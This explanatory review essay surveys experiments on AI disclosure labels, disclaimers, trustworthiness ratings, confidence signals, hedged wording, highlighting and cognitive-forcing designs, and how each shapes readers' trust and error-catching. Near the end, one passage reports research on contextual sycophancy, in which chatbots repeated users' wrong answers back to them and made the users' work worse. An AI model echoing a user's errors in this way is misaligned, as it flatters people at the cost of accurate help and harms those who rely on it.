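Even the small fall in rated accuracy may be justified. If journalists' articles were right 95% of the time and AI articles 91%, learning that AI wrote an article should lower a reader's confidence in it by four percentage points. Lowering it would be a mistake if the two were equally accurate.

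### A label on true and false posts

Most worryingly, Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang report that an AI label made true posts less credible and false posts more credible in an experiment in China (*AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good*, 2026, press release).

In spring 2024, 433 people each rated the reliability of eight posts from 1 to 5. GPT-4 wrote the posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four gave correct information about food safety or disease prevention, and four repeated rumours that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. For each post, software randomly showed or omitted a red notice at the top saying that the post had been detected as AI-generated.

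The published coefficients give the following average ratings, in points above or below a true post with a label:

| | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 |

Without labels, people rated true posts 0.84 points higher than false ones. Adding labels eliminated this difference, lowering the ratings of true posts by 0.21 points and raising those of false posts by 0.71.

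For these eight posts, the pattern is far too strong to be chance. It held when Lin and Zhang allowed for some posts being more believable than others, and when they allowed for what people already knew. But those checks cannot show whether a label would have the same effect on other posts. Each topic had only two false posts, and the results differed a lot between topics. Among people with average attitudes to AI, the label raised the credibility of false posts about food by about 1.05 points. The overall average implies a rise of only about 0.37 points for false posts about disease.

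The explanation is also uncertain. Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes a false claim sound more factual. That should have helped true posts as well. To explain why it did not, they add that people think of AI as cold and poor at explaining things. They had predicted the opposite pattern and proposed this combination after seeing the results. More simply, the label may have made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that people in an earlier test found credible and false ones that they did not, so the ratings for each kind had more room to move towards the other. But reduced certainty would not easily explain why the ratings for false posts moved so much further.

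A low opinion of AI did little to protect people from being misled by the label. The label still raised their ratings of false posts about food by about 0.7 points, and it lowered their ratings of true posts more than it lowered other people's.

Li and Yang (2024) offer some support, finding that AI labels could slightly raise the perceived accuracy of misinformation. For other posts, a slight rise seems a more plausible guess than 0.71 points.

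AI labels lowered the credibility of true text by similar amounts in Britain and China (4% and 5% of the scale). Li and Aral found an even smaller gap between answers labelled as AI and those labelled as ordinary search. The evidence on false text is thin, but none of it suggests that an AI label lowers belief in wrong answers more than in right ones.

### Disclaimers

As of January 2026, ChatGPT displayed a standing notice that it can make mistakes and that users should consider checking important information. Researchers in Germany tested a similar disclaimer in October 2023. They asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then showed them a conversation with a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. Half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality.

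The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, so a smaller effect is still possible.

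Many participants probably missed or forgot the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's sources. Excluding those who failed gave much the same result, but with fewer than half of the participants left, the analysis could detect only a fairly large effect.

All the information about sunscreen was correct, so ignoring the disclaimer did no harm in this case. The disclaimer could be quite useful if people ignore it only when an answer seems sound, but it is useless if they also ignore it when an answer is wrong. An experiment would need to include wrong answers to distinguish these possibilities.

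Readers may also have had good reason not to react, since someone who already expects a chatbot to make mistakes learns nothing from a notice that it can. An error rate would be more informative because it would help readers decide which answers to check.

The same researchers ran a second experiment with 1,059 people in February 2024. Some participants read that the sunscreen advice came from ChatAI and others that it came from a human scientist, with no disclaimer in either case. People rated the scientist 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11. Ratings of the information's credibility differed less, at 5.38 for the scientist and 4.96 for the chatbot.

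The researchers also varied whether the text appeared all at once or gradually, like messages in a live chat. Participants rated gradual text as more objective, and the effect was about as large as that of attributing the advice to a scientist (standardised coefficients of 0.19 and 0.18). Gradual display is no evidence of accuracy, but it influenced ratings more than a disclaimer about accuracy did in the first experiment, which had different participants.

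### Traffic-light ratings

Ratings can have a much larger effect. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German speakers pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, each with an invented brand's logo. Most pictures also included a traffic light. Participants read that it showed how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, with green for high, yellow for intermediate and red for low.

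People trusted products with a green light most and those with a red light least. Acceptance and intention to use followed the same order, and people were willing to pay more for products with better ratings. Short advertising slogans made no difference.

The ratings did not affect people's opinions of the brands. Participants saw each brand only once with its product, and may not have remembered which light went with which logo. Pfeuffer suggests that repeated exposure might have an effect. For a company such as Google, which people see every day, one product's poor rating could damage its reputation over time or make little difference to an opinion formed over many years.

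People trusted products with no light about as much as those with a yellow one. Pfeuffer calls this a bias and argues that it shows the need for compulsory ratings. But an intermediate guess is quite reasonable for someone who knows only what a product looks like. The guess could still be badly wrong for a particular product, which is a better argument for giving people more information.

The experiment also made the ratings unusually likely to influence participants, who each saw red, yellow and green lights in turn and had little else to go on. Someone who has used an assistant for a year can weigh a rating against their own experience.

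### When a rating is wrong

Pfeuffer paired the lights with the products at random, so a green light was no evidence of quality. People still trusted the green products more, but they had no way of knowing the pairing was random, and the instructions gave them a reason to believe the ratings. The experiment shows that people understand such ratings and act on them, but it cannot show that ratings make trust better calibrated, which depends on whether the ratings are accurate.

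Suppose half of all AI systems are right 95% of the time and the other half 80%. A testing body tries to give the better systems a green light and the worse ones a red light. If it grades 90% of systems correctly, answers from systems with a green light are right 93.5% of the time on average. If it grades only 60% correctly, the figure is 89%.

If a wrong answer harms a reader ten times as much as a right one helps, the reader should accept an answer unchecked only when it is more than about 91% likely to be right. Answers from systems with a green light meet that threshold if the testing body is good, but not if it is poor. Readers can't tell which from the light itself, so a poor testing body could lead them to rely more than they should on the systems it approves and less than they should on those it fails.

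A rating can mislead people even when the testing was sound. The Commission's seven criteria include privacy and fairness as well as technical reliability, so a system could earn a good overall grade while giving more wrong answers than a rival. Ratings also go out of date when a company replaces the model behind a product.

### What disclosure costs the deployer

A company or public body that publishes AI-written text has to weigh the drawbacks of admitting it against the risk of being found out. Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested both in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, with 1,500 American adults in December 2024. Participants saw four real social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss.

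Some participants saw posts with a badge and a caption stating that AI had generated or edited them. Others saw posts with no mention of AI, or with a statement that the CDC had not used it. A final group saw ordinary posts and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the posts.

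| Change in ratings (1 to 7) | Disclosed at the start | Revealed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the posts | −0.18 | Already rated |
| Trustworthiness of the CDC | −0.01 | −0.51 |

Disclosing the use of AI at the start made the posts seem slightly less credible but left trust in the CDC almost unchanged. Disclosing it afterwards reduced trust in the CDC much more. However, the late notice also included an accusation that the agency had hidden something, so people may have been reacting to the alleged concealment rather than the timing. An organisation that announced its use of AI late but voluntarily might lose less trust.

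In the study by Long and colleagues, people who saw a disclosure also had 17% lower odds of answering correctly on the quiz about the posts. With an average score of 6.3 out of 8, that amounts to about a quarter of a question, which is a smaller loss than the 17% drop in retained information that the paper reports. The effect is still undesirable when the health advice is accurate.

Whether a deployer does better by disclosing or hiding its use of AI depends on the chance of exposure. If it valued a point of credibility for its posts as much as a point of trust in itself, it would lose 0.19 points by disclosing and 0.51 if exposed. Hiding would then be better only if the chance of exposure was below about 37%. The real threshold is probably lower, because trust in an institution affects everything it publishes. Participants did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it, which may tempt organisations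 to hide it.

Posts labelled as "edited" by AI lost about as much credibility as posts labelled as "generated" by it. Long and colleagues contrast this with research by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people assume AI wrote all of a labelled text. In that research, the loss of trust disappeared when people read a definition explaining that AI had played only a limited part. If a doctor has reviewed a text, a hospital might therefore do better to say so.

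This dilemma hardly arises for Google's summaries, because "AI" is part of the product's name. It matters more for a bank, hospital or newspaper whose customers assume a person wrote what they are reading.

### What EU law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act makes some disclosure mandatory. Its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Some of these duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Google is the provider of AI Overviews.

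Providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that under the Commission's guidelines, a chatbot on an online platform does not meet this exception if users might mistake its output for a person's. Systems that only recommend content fall outside this duty because they do not converse with or respond to the user in the required way.

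Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The law firm Covington reports that the draft guidelines counted AI-written summaries among the outputs that need marking. These marks may be invisible to readers, so they need not affect trust. The Act also requires visible labels in certain cases, including on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* explains.

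Article 50 concerns whether AI produced the text, not the text's accuracy. It does not require a provider to publish an error rate or obtain a trustworthiness rating, and the provider can comply by putting the same AI label on every answer.

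## Confidence scores, highlighting and hedged wording

AI labels and disclaimers are usually the same on every answer, but a confidence signal changes with the answer. It may be a percentage, a coloured highlight on a doubtful number, or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". It can help readers decide which answers to doubt, as long as low confidence appears mainly on wrong answers.

### When a confidence signal helps

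In the earlier hypothetical example, a company gives 1,000 answers, 910 of them right. Its readers accept 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Suppose the company marks 200 answers as "low confidence", and each mark halves the chance that a reader accepts the answer. If it picks the 200 at random, about 18 of them will be wrong. More informative marks might cover 54 of the 90 wrong answers and 146 of the right ones.

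| | No marks | Random marks | Informative marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 728 | 655 | 670 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54 | 49 | 38 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

Random marks reduce acceptance of both right and wrong answers by a tenth, much as a disclaimer might. Informative marks help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. But they still lead readers to reject 58 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones, because most of the marked answers are right. Readers who simply distrust marked answers therefore benefit only if a wrong answer does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. With random marks, the threshold is about 13.5 times.

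The marks are more useful to readers who check the marked answers than to readers who reject them. Checking all 200 would expose 54 errors if the marks were informative, but only 18 if they were random. With informative marks, 95.5% of the 800 unmarked answers would be right, just enough for the drug dose example, where the reader had to be about 95% sure.

Like a person's trust, a confidence score can be calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. To help find them, it must discriminate between right and wrong answers. Researchers often measure this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The informative marks in the example have an AUC of 0.72, if ties count as half.

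Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that AUCs for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with an AUC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To cut the error rate to 5% by dropping the answers the model was least confident in, they also had to drop 52% of the right answers. Even with an AUC of 0.85, they would have had to drop about 28% of the right answers.

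### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They scored the replies with the Brier score:

- Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. A model that guessed at random among four options and always gave a probability of 25% would score 0.1875.

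Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103 each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, and five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored a worse 0.143, so its confidence must have carried some information about which answers were right.

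These questions were unlike most searches. One asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and another for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models released since the test may do better, but Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, did worse than the older ones. Within each family, larger models did better than smaller ones.

Reported confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy on other questions. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 was one of the two most accurate models, but its reported confidence had no clear correlation with its accuracy (−0.09, indistinguishable from zero). In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, chatbots answered factual questions that they could not look up, and their confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong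 ones. People did about as badly when they judged their own answers.

A company can't assume that a percentage from its model is worth showing to readers. It would first have to test the model on the kinds of questions readers ask, and again whenever the model changes.

### The gap between readers' confidence and the model's accuracy

Researchers can also calculate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers as it generates text, but readers normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this confidence readers pick up from the text. In the study, 122 people read answers with ordinary explanations from one of three models and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

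Another 179 people saw answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched that confidence. The table gives the AUC in each case.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
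| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matched wording narrowed the gap between readers and the models on this task by one-third to two-thirds. It also brought readers' confidence closer to the models' accuracy, reducing the average difference from 26 to 15 percentage points for GPT-3.5, from 29 to 23 for PaLM 2 and from 17 to 11 for GPT-4o mini.

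Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how accurate these models are. That may partly reflect the choice of questions, because the researchers included an unusually large share that the models had low confidence in answering. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have appeared to overestimate it. The choice of questions does not affect the AUC figures in the same way, because someone who rates every answer too highly can still rate right answers higher than wrong ones.

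The improvement from matched wording is probably somewhat overstated. Nobody used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and the researchers chose the best-performing cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" using the same data on which they measured the improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, which was still better than with ordinary explanations.

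Longer explanations also made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence giving the answer and the model's confidence.

Matched wording helped people tell which answers were doubtful, but it did not make their final answers more accurate, because most of them did not know enough about subjects such as physics to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

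### Hedged wording

People respond strongly to small differences in wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. Steyvers and colleagues describe the experiment as a simulated trivia task without real AI answers.

| Opening phrase | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
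| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that. Hedges may have less effect in practice, because someone reading a full explanation would have more information to judge by than an opening phrase.

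Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on longer answers. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any other source they liked. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers from an invented AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. In one of these three groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The third saw answers without hedges.

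People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system's answers and agreed with them less often than people who saw no hedges, but they answered more questions correctly themselves. They still accepted some of the system's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. Accuracy still rose, which means that people rejected more wrong answers than right ones. Right and wrong answers were equally common, so becoming equally reluctant to accept both would not have helped. The most likely reason for the gain is that the hedges prompted some people to look elsewhere, which people can do in a search engine but could not usefully do in the Steyvers experiments.

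Random hedges might not help if the AI were right more often, because users would have more right answers to reject. In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends first-person hedges to reduce over-reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises companies to test them with their own users.

Yona and colleagues argue that a model should hedge only when its internal confidence in that answer is low. "I am uncertain" would then mean that the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. Hedging this way is easier than hedging every error, and readers could learn what the hedge means. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so an answer without a hedge could still be wrong. For example, a search summary based on a satirical post might make the same false claim each time.

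### Colour-coded highlighting

The strongest evidence that a confidence signal can help people catch errors comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). The first experiment, in spring 2023, measured the problem of uncaught errors. Ninety Americans chose delivery vehicles by working out which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Each made five choices, using either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool based on GPT-3.5.

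People with the AI tool took about half as long per choice as those with ordinary search (1.6 minutes compared with 3.4) and were about as accurate on the first four choices (95.3% compared with 92.3%). The fifth choice involved a Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of people with the AI tool got that choice right, compared with 93% of those with ordinary search.

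On the fifth choice, all 27 people who got wrong information from the AI tool picked the wrong vehicle, and all 24 who got accurate information picked the right one. None of the 27 asked again about a particular measurement. Most of those who made a single query and got a wrong answer had pasted the whole question into the search box, while the 11 people who made four or more queries all got accurate replies. Yet the group with the AI tool rated its results about as reliable as the other group did, and enjoyed the experience more (4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.10).

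In the second experiment, 120 people made three such choices, all with an AI tool that was likely to make a mistake on the third. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements highlighted in green if the model had assigned them a probability above 50%, and in red otherwise. A third group saw only the red highlighting. Accuracy on the first two choices was high in all three groups.

| | No highlighting | Red and green | Red only |
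|---|---|---|---|
| Third choice correct | 26% | 58% | 53% |
| Rated reliability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Highlighting helped mainly by prompting people to check the tool's answers. Among people with highlighting who began by asking for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 made a meaningful follow-up query on the third choice, where the tool was wrong, compared with 5 of 24 on the second, where it was right. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 followed up on either choice. Highlighting helped people catch more errors without rejecting noticeably more right answers.

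The experiment tested highlighting under nearly ideal conditions. The researchers supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third choice. Red highlighting therefore appeared mostly where the tool was wrong, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right number. In real use, the same model might repeat the error. Even with these advantages, over 40% of people with highlighting chose the wrong vehicle, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

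A low probability also doesn't always indicate uncertainty about a fact, since the probability may be split between two ways of saying the same thing. Spatharioti and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues on AI-written code, in which highlighting the parts that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the parts with a low probability under the model.

Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust whether confidence was high or low. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefit Spatharioti and colleagues found, because the two experiments measured different things. Li and Aral's participants rated answers but didn't make decisions that could be right or wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted individual measurements, let people ask again and counted how often they chose correctly.

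The reliability ratings lean slightly in the same direction as Li and Aral's result. Ratings were 0.3 points lower with red highlighting alone than with no highlighting, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Red highlighting may therefore make a tool seem slightly less reliable even though it leads twice as many people to the right choice.

### Labels and percentages

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) compared several designs on a much larger scale. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating acceleration, or dosing a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

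Some people saw a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label, the same message in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw icons for the sources, with or without a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Another group saw none of these. People rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again.

Before people learned whether the answer was right, they gave the highest trust ratings to chatbots with confidence labels, followed by those with source icons. The differences between designs were small, and the only statistically significant ones were between each of these two designs and percentages, which scored lowest. Afterwards, design had no significant effect on trust, but whether the answer had been right had a very large one (1.9 standard deviations).

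No design was shown to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. High-confidence signals raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5, and this effect did not depend significantly on whether the answer was right. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so an arbitrary confidence signal changed ratings as much as the answer's correctness did. Warren and colleagues report that source icons did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones either, but participants saw the icons in a screenshot and could not click on them.

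The confidence signals could not indicate accuracy, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence to answers regardless of whether they were right. The result matches the random marks in the invented example. It shows that people respond to confidence signals, but it doesn't show how well they would do with accurate ones.

Warren and colleagues suggest that companies should err on the side of expressing low confidence, because trust fell especially far when a confident answer was wrong. Part of that extra fall may be the loss of the trust that the high-confidence signal had added. Too much caution could also lead people to rely on AI answers less than they should.

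Even an accurate percentage could mislead people who misunderstand it. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to verify it. If the scores were well calibrated and that person accepted many answers marked 85% without checking them, about 15% of those answers would be wrong.

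## Warnings, added steps and withheld answers

Confidence signals change how an answer looks. A designer can also warn people before they read the answer, make them think first, or withhold it. These measures are harder to ignore than a label, but they require more effort from the reader.

### Warnings about a one-sided ranking

In spring 2015, Epstein and colleagues tested whether telling people about a biased ranking would stop it from changing their votes. Their 3,600 participants came from 39 countries, though 86% were from the United States and 11% from India. Each person read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, who were competing to be Britain's prime minister, and said whom they would vote for. They could then use a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes before voting again.

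All participants could reach the same 30 real web pages, spread over five pages of results. A third saw the pages that favoured Cameron first, a third saw those that favoured Miliband first, and the rest saw the two kinds alternate. Among participants with a one-sided ranking, some got no alert, some saw a banner that showed a caution symbol and named the candidate the ranking favoured, and some saw both the banner and a marker beside every result showing which candidate that result favoured.

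| | No alert | Banner | Banner and markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Gap in preference between the two biased groups (11-point scale) | 2.71 | 1.70 | 0.75 |
| People who mentioned the bias afterwards | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |

The banner removed a little over two-fifths of the shift in votes, and the banner with markers removed about two-thirds. The remaining shift of 13.8% was far too large to be chance. The markers seem to have worked partly by changing what people read. People who saw them spent more time on the 16th result and clicked it more often, because the markers switched from one candidate to the other there.

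Part of the improvement came from people moving their vote away from the favoured candidate, which more people did with the detailed alert than with no alert. Some may have found the other side's pages convincing, but others may have resented the attempt to influence them. If resentment was a cause, a mistaken alert could shift votes too. The alerts in this experiment were accurate because four people had rated every web page beforehand. A live search engine would need software to rate pages, and Epstein and colleagues cite research in which even trained people identified biased language with less than 60% accuracy.

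The alerts moved people's preferences closer to those of people who saw a balanced ranking. But a vote has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the alerts made people better at telling true claims from false ones. Epstein and colleagues conclude that only alternating the results removes the ranking's effect completely. This is nearly true by definition, since a balanced ranking favours no candidate, but it is a fair argument for fixing a ranking instead of warning people about it.

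Vague warnings seem to do much less. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading health information had little or no effect on what people knew or thought about vaccination unless it came with clear facts.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people as they make a decision so that they have to think about the problem. Doctors have used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

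In the experiment, 199 Americans saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a confidence score. The three forcing designs delayed the same suggestion and explanation: one until people had given their own answer, one for 30 seconds, and one until they clicked a button to request them.

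| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient identified, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient identified when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. But when the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design were still much less likely to find the right ingredient than people who had no AI.

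Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the forcing designs made people miss some right answers. The averages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, people identified the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. This fall could be chance, but even if it is real, sensitivity (d') rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so forcing helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones and also made them more reluctant to accept either.

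If these rates stayed the same, forcing would be less worthwhile with a more accurate AI. With an AI that was right 91% of the time, people would identify the right ingredient in about 66% of cases without forcing and 63% with it. Out of 1,000 suggestions, forcing would lead them to follow about 14 fewer wrong ones and 45 fewer right ones. It would be worthwhile only if the harm from following a wrong suggestion were more than about three times the benefit of following a right one.

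### Added steps with language models

People who answer a question themselves before seeing AI advice can still misjudge when to follow it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment with GPT-4o in which all 400 participants answered each question alone before seeing any advice. They solved two logic problems from the admission test for American law schools and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. About half of the advice was wrong. On the logic problems, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if participants had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice when one of them was right.

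One group received advice without its conclusion. GPT-4o argued for an option in a logic problem without naming it, or set out the calculation for a jar without the last step, so readers had to work out the recommendation themselves. They were significantly better at resisting bad advice on both tasks, but they took significantly longer. They also used good advice less often. This drop could be due to chance on the logic problems, but it was significant on the jars when the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance.

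Withholding the conclusion therefore seems mainly to have reduced acceptance. It did not make final answers significantly more accurate on either task. Bo and colleagues also report the ratio of the acceptance rate for good advice to the rate for bad advice, which rose on the logic problems, though not significantly. This ratio can rise even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad. In the earlier example of a notice that only made readers more reluctant, acceptance fell from 80% to 74% for good advice and from 60% to 52% for bad advice, so the ratio rose from 1.33 to 1.42.

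Surprisingly, the simplest measure worked best on the logic problems. A sentence after every answer, reminding people to verify it and adapt it to their own problem, reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. It had no such benefit on the jars. The reminder may have prompted people to reread the logic problem and check the argument, whereas a photograph of a jar offers little to check. People might also stop noticing the sentence after a few weeks.

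There is less evidence for asking people questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks. An AI produced a plan and a draft for each, and three of the five contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

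The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduces over-reliance, but neither group differed significantly from the people who got no questions. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw results but the least accurate in the adjusted analysis, which also reverses which tasks were harder. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong judgements in that analysis.

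A chatbot that asks for the user's answer first may also repeat that answer back. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* that users' mistakes carried over into the AI's replies, which made both the advice and the users' final work worse. Teaching people about AI and how to write prompts reduced the direct copying of their wrong rankings but did not stop their errors from spreading. A search engine that asks people to guess first should therefore keep the guess away from the model that writes the answer.

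### What the extra effort costs, and who pays

People may dislike the designs that help them. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. In the direct comparison, the forcing designs scored lower for trust and preference, but both differences could be due to chance, so the result is weaker than the paper's summary implies. People found those designs significantly more complex. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people considered the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most flawed work.

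Added steps slow readers down on every answer, including the correct ones. Suppose a search engine that is right 91% of the time made people wait 30 seconds for each answer, and the wait worked as well as the forcing designs did on average. Out of 1,000 answers, readers would accept about 14 fewer wrong ones and spend more than eight hours waiting. That is about 35 minutes for each error avoided, which is well worth it if the error could be a dangerous drug dose but far too long for a pub quiz question.

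The benefit may also be uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups gained about equally on the simpler task of identifying the ingredient.

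A company loses business if impatient users go to a competitor, while a wrong answer mostly harms the person who believed it. A company that chose its design by user ratings would have little reason to add a delay.

### Moving, folding and pairing answers

A company can move an AI summary lower on the page without making anyone wait. In an experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, moving the summary from the top of a mock results page to the middle slightly weakened its effect on attitudes. But a lower summary probably persuades fewer people whether it is right or wrong, so the move would improve people's judgement only if they used the links above the summary to check what it says.

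If the summary were folded behind a button, people would have to ask for it. The closest test is the on-request design in the meal experiment, which did about as well as the other two forcing designs. However, the button takes only one click, so someone who searches because they don't know the answer may press it immediately, without forming a view of their own.

A system could also give the evidence for and against each possible answer and recommend none of them, as in the Evaluative AI proposal described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. This suits contested questions, and the alternating results in the election experiment are some evidence that balance prevents one side from gaining an advantage. The approach is less suitable for settled facts. If a wrong answer gets as much space as the right one, readers who knew nothing beforehand may end up less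 sure of the truth than if they had read a summary that is usually correct.

### Summaries that Google has withheld

Google says it holds back AI summaries on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics, but it does not publish the rules. Xu and colleagues found summaries on 7.5% of trending searches about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government, compared with 13.7% overall. The rate for health searches was 26.6%, so Google does not treat all sensitive topics alike. An audit by Grossman and colleagues found that questions about what a named American politician is known for nearly always produced a summary, so the low rate for politics also depends on the type of search.

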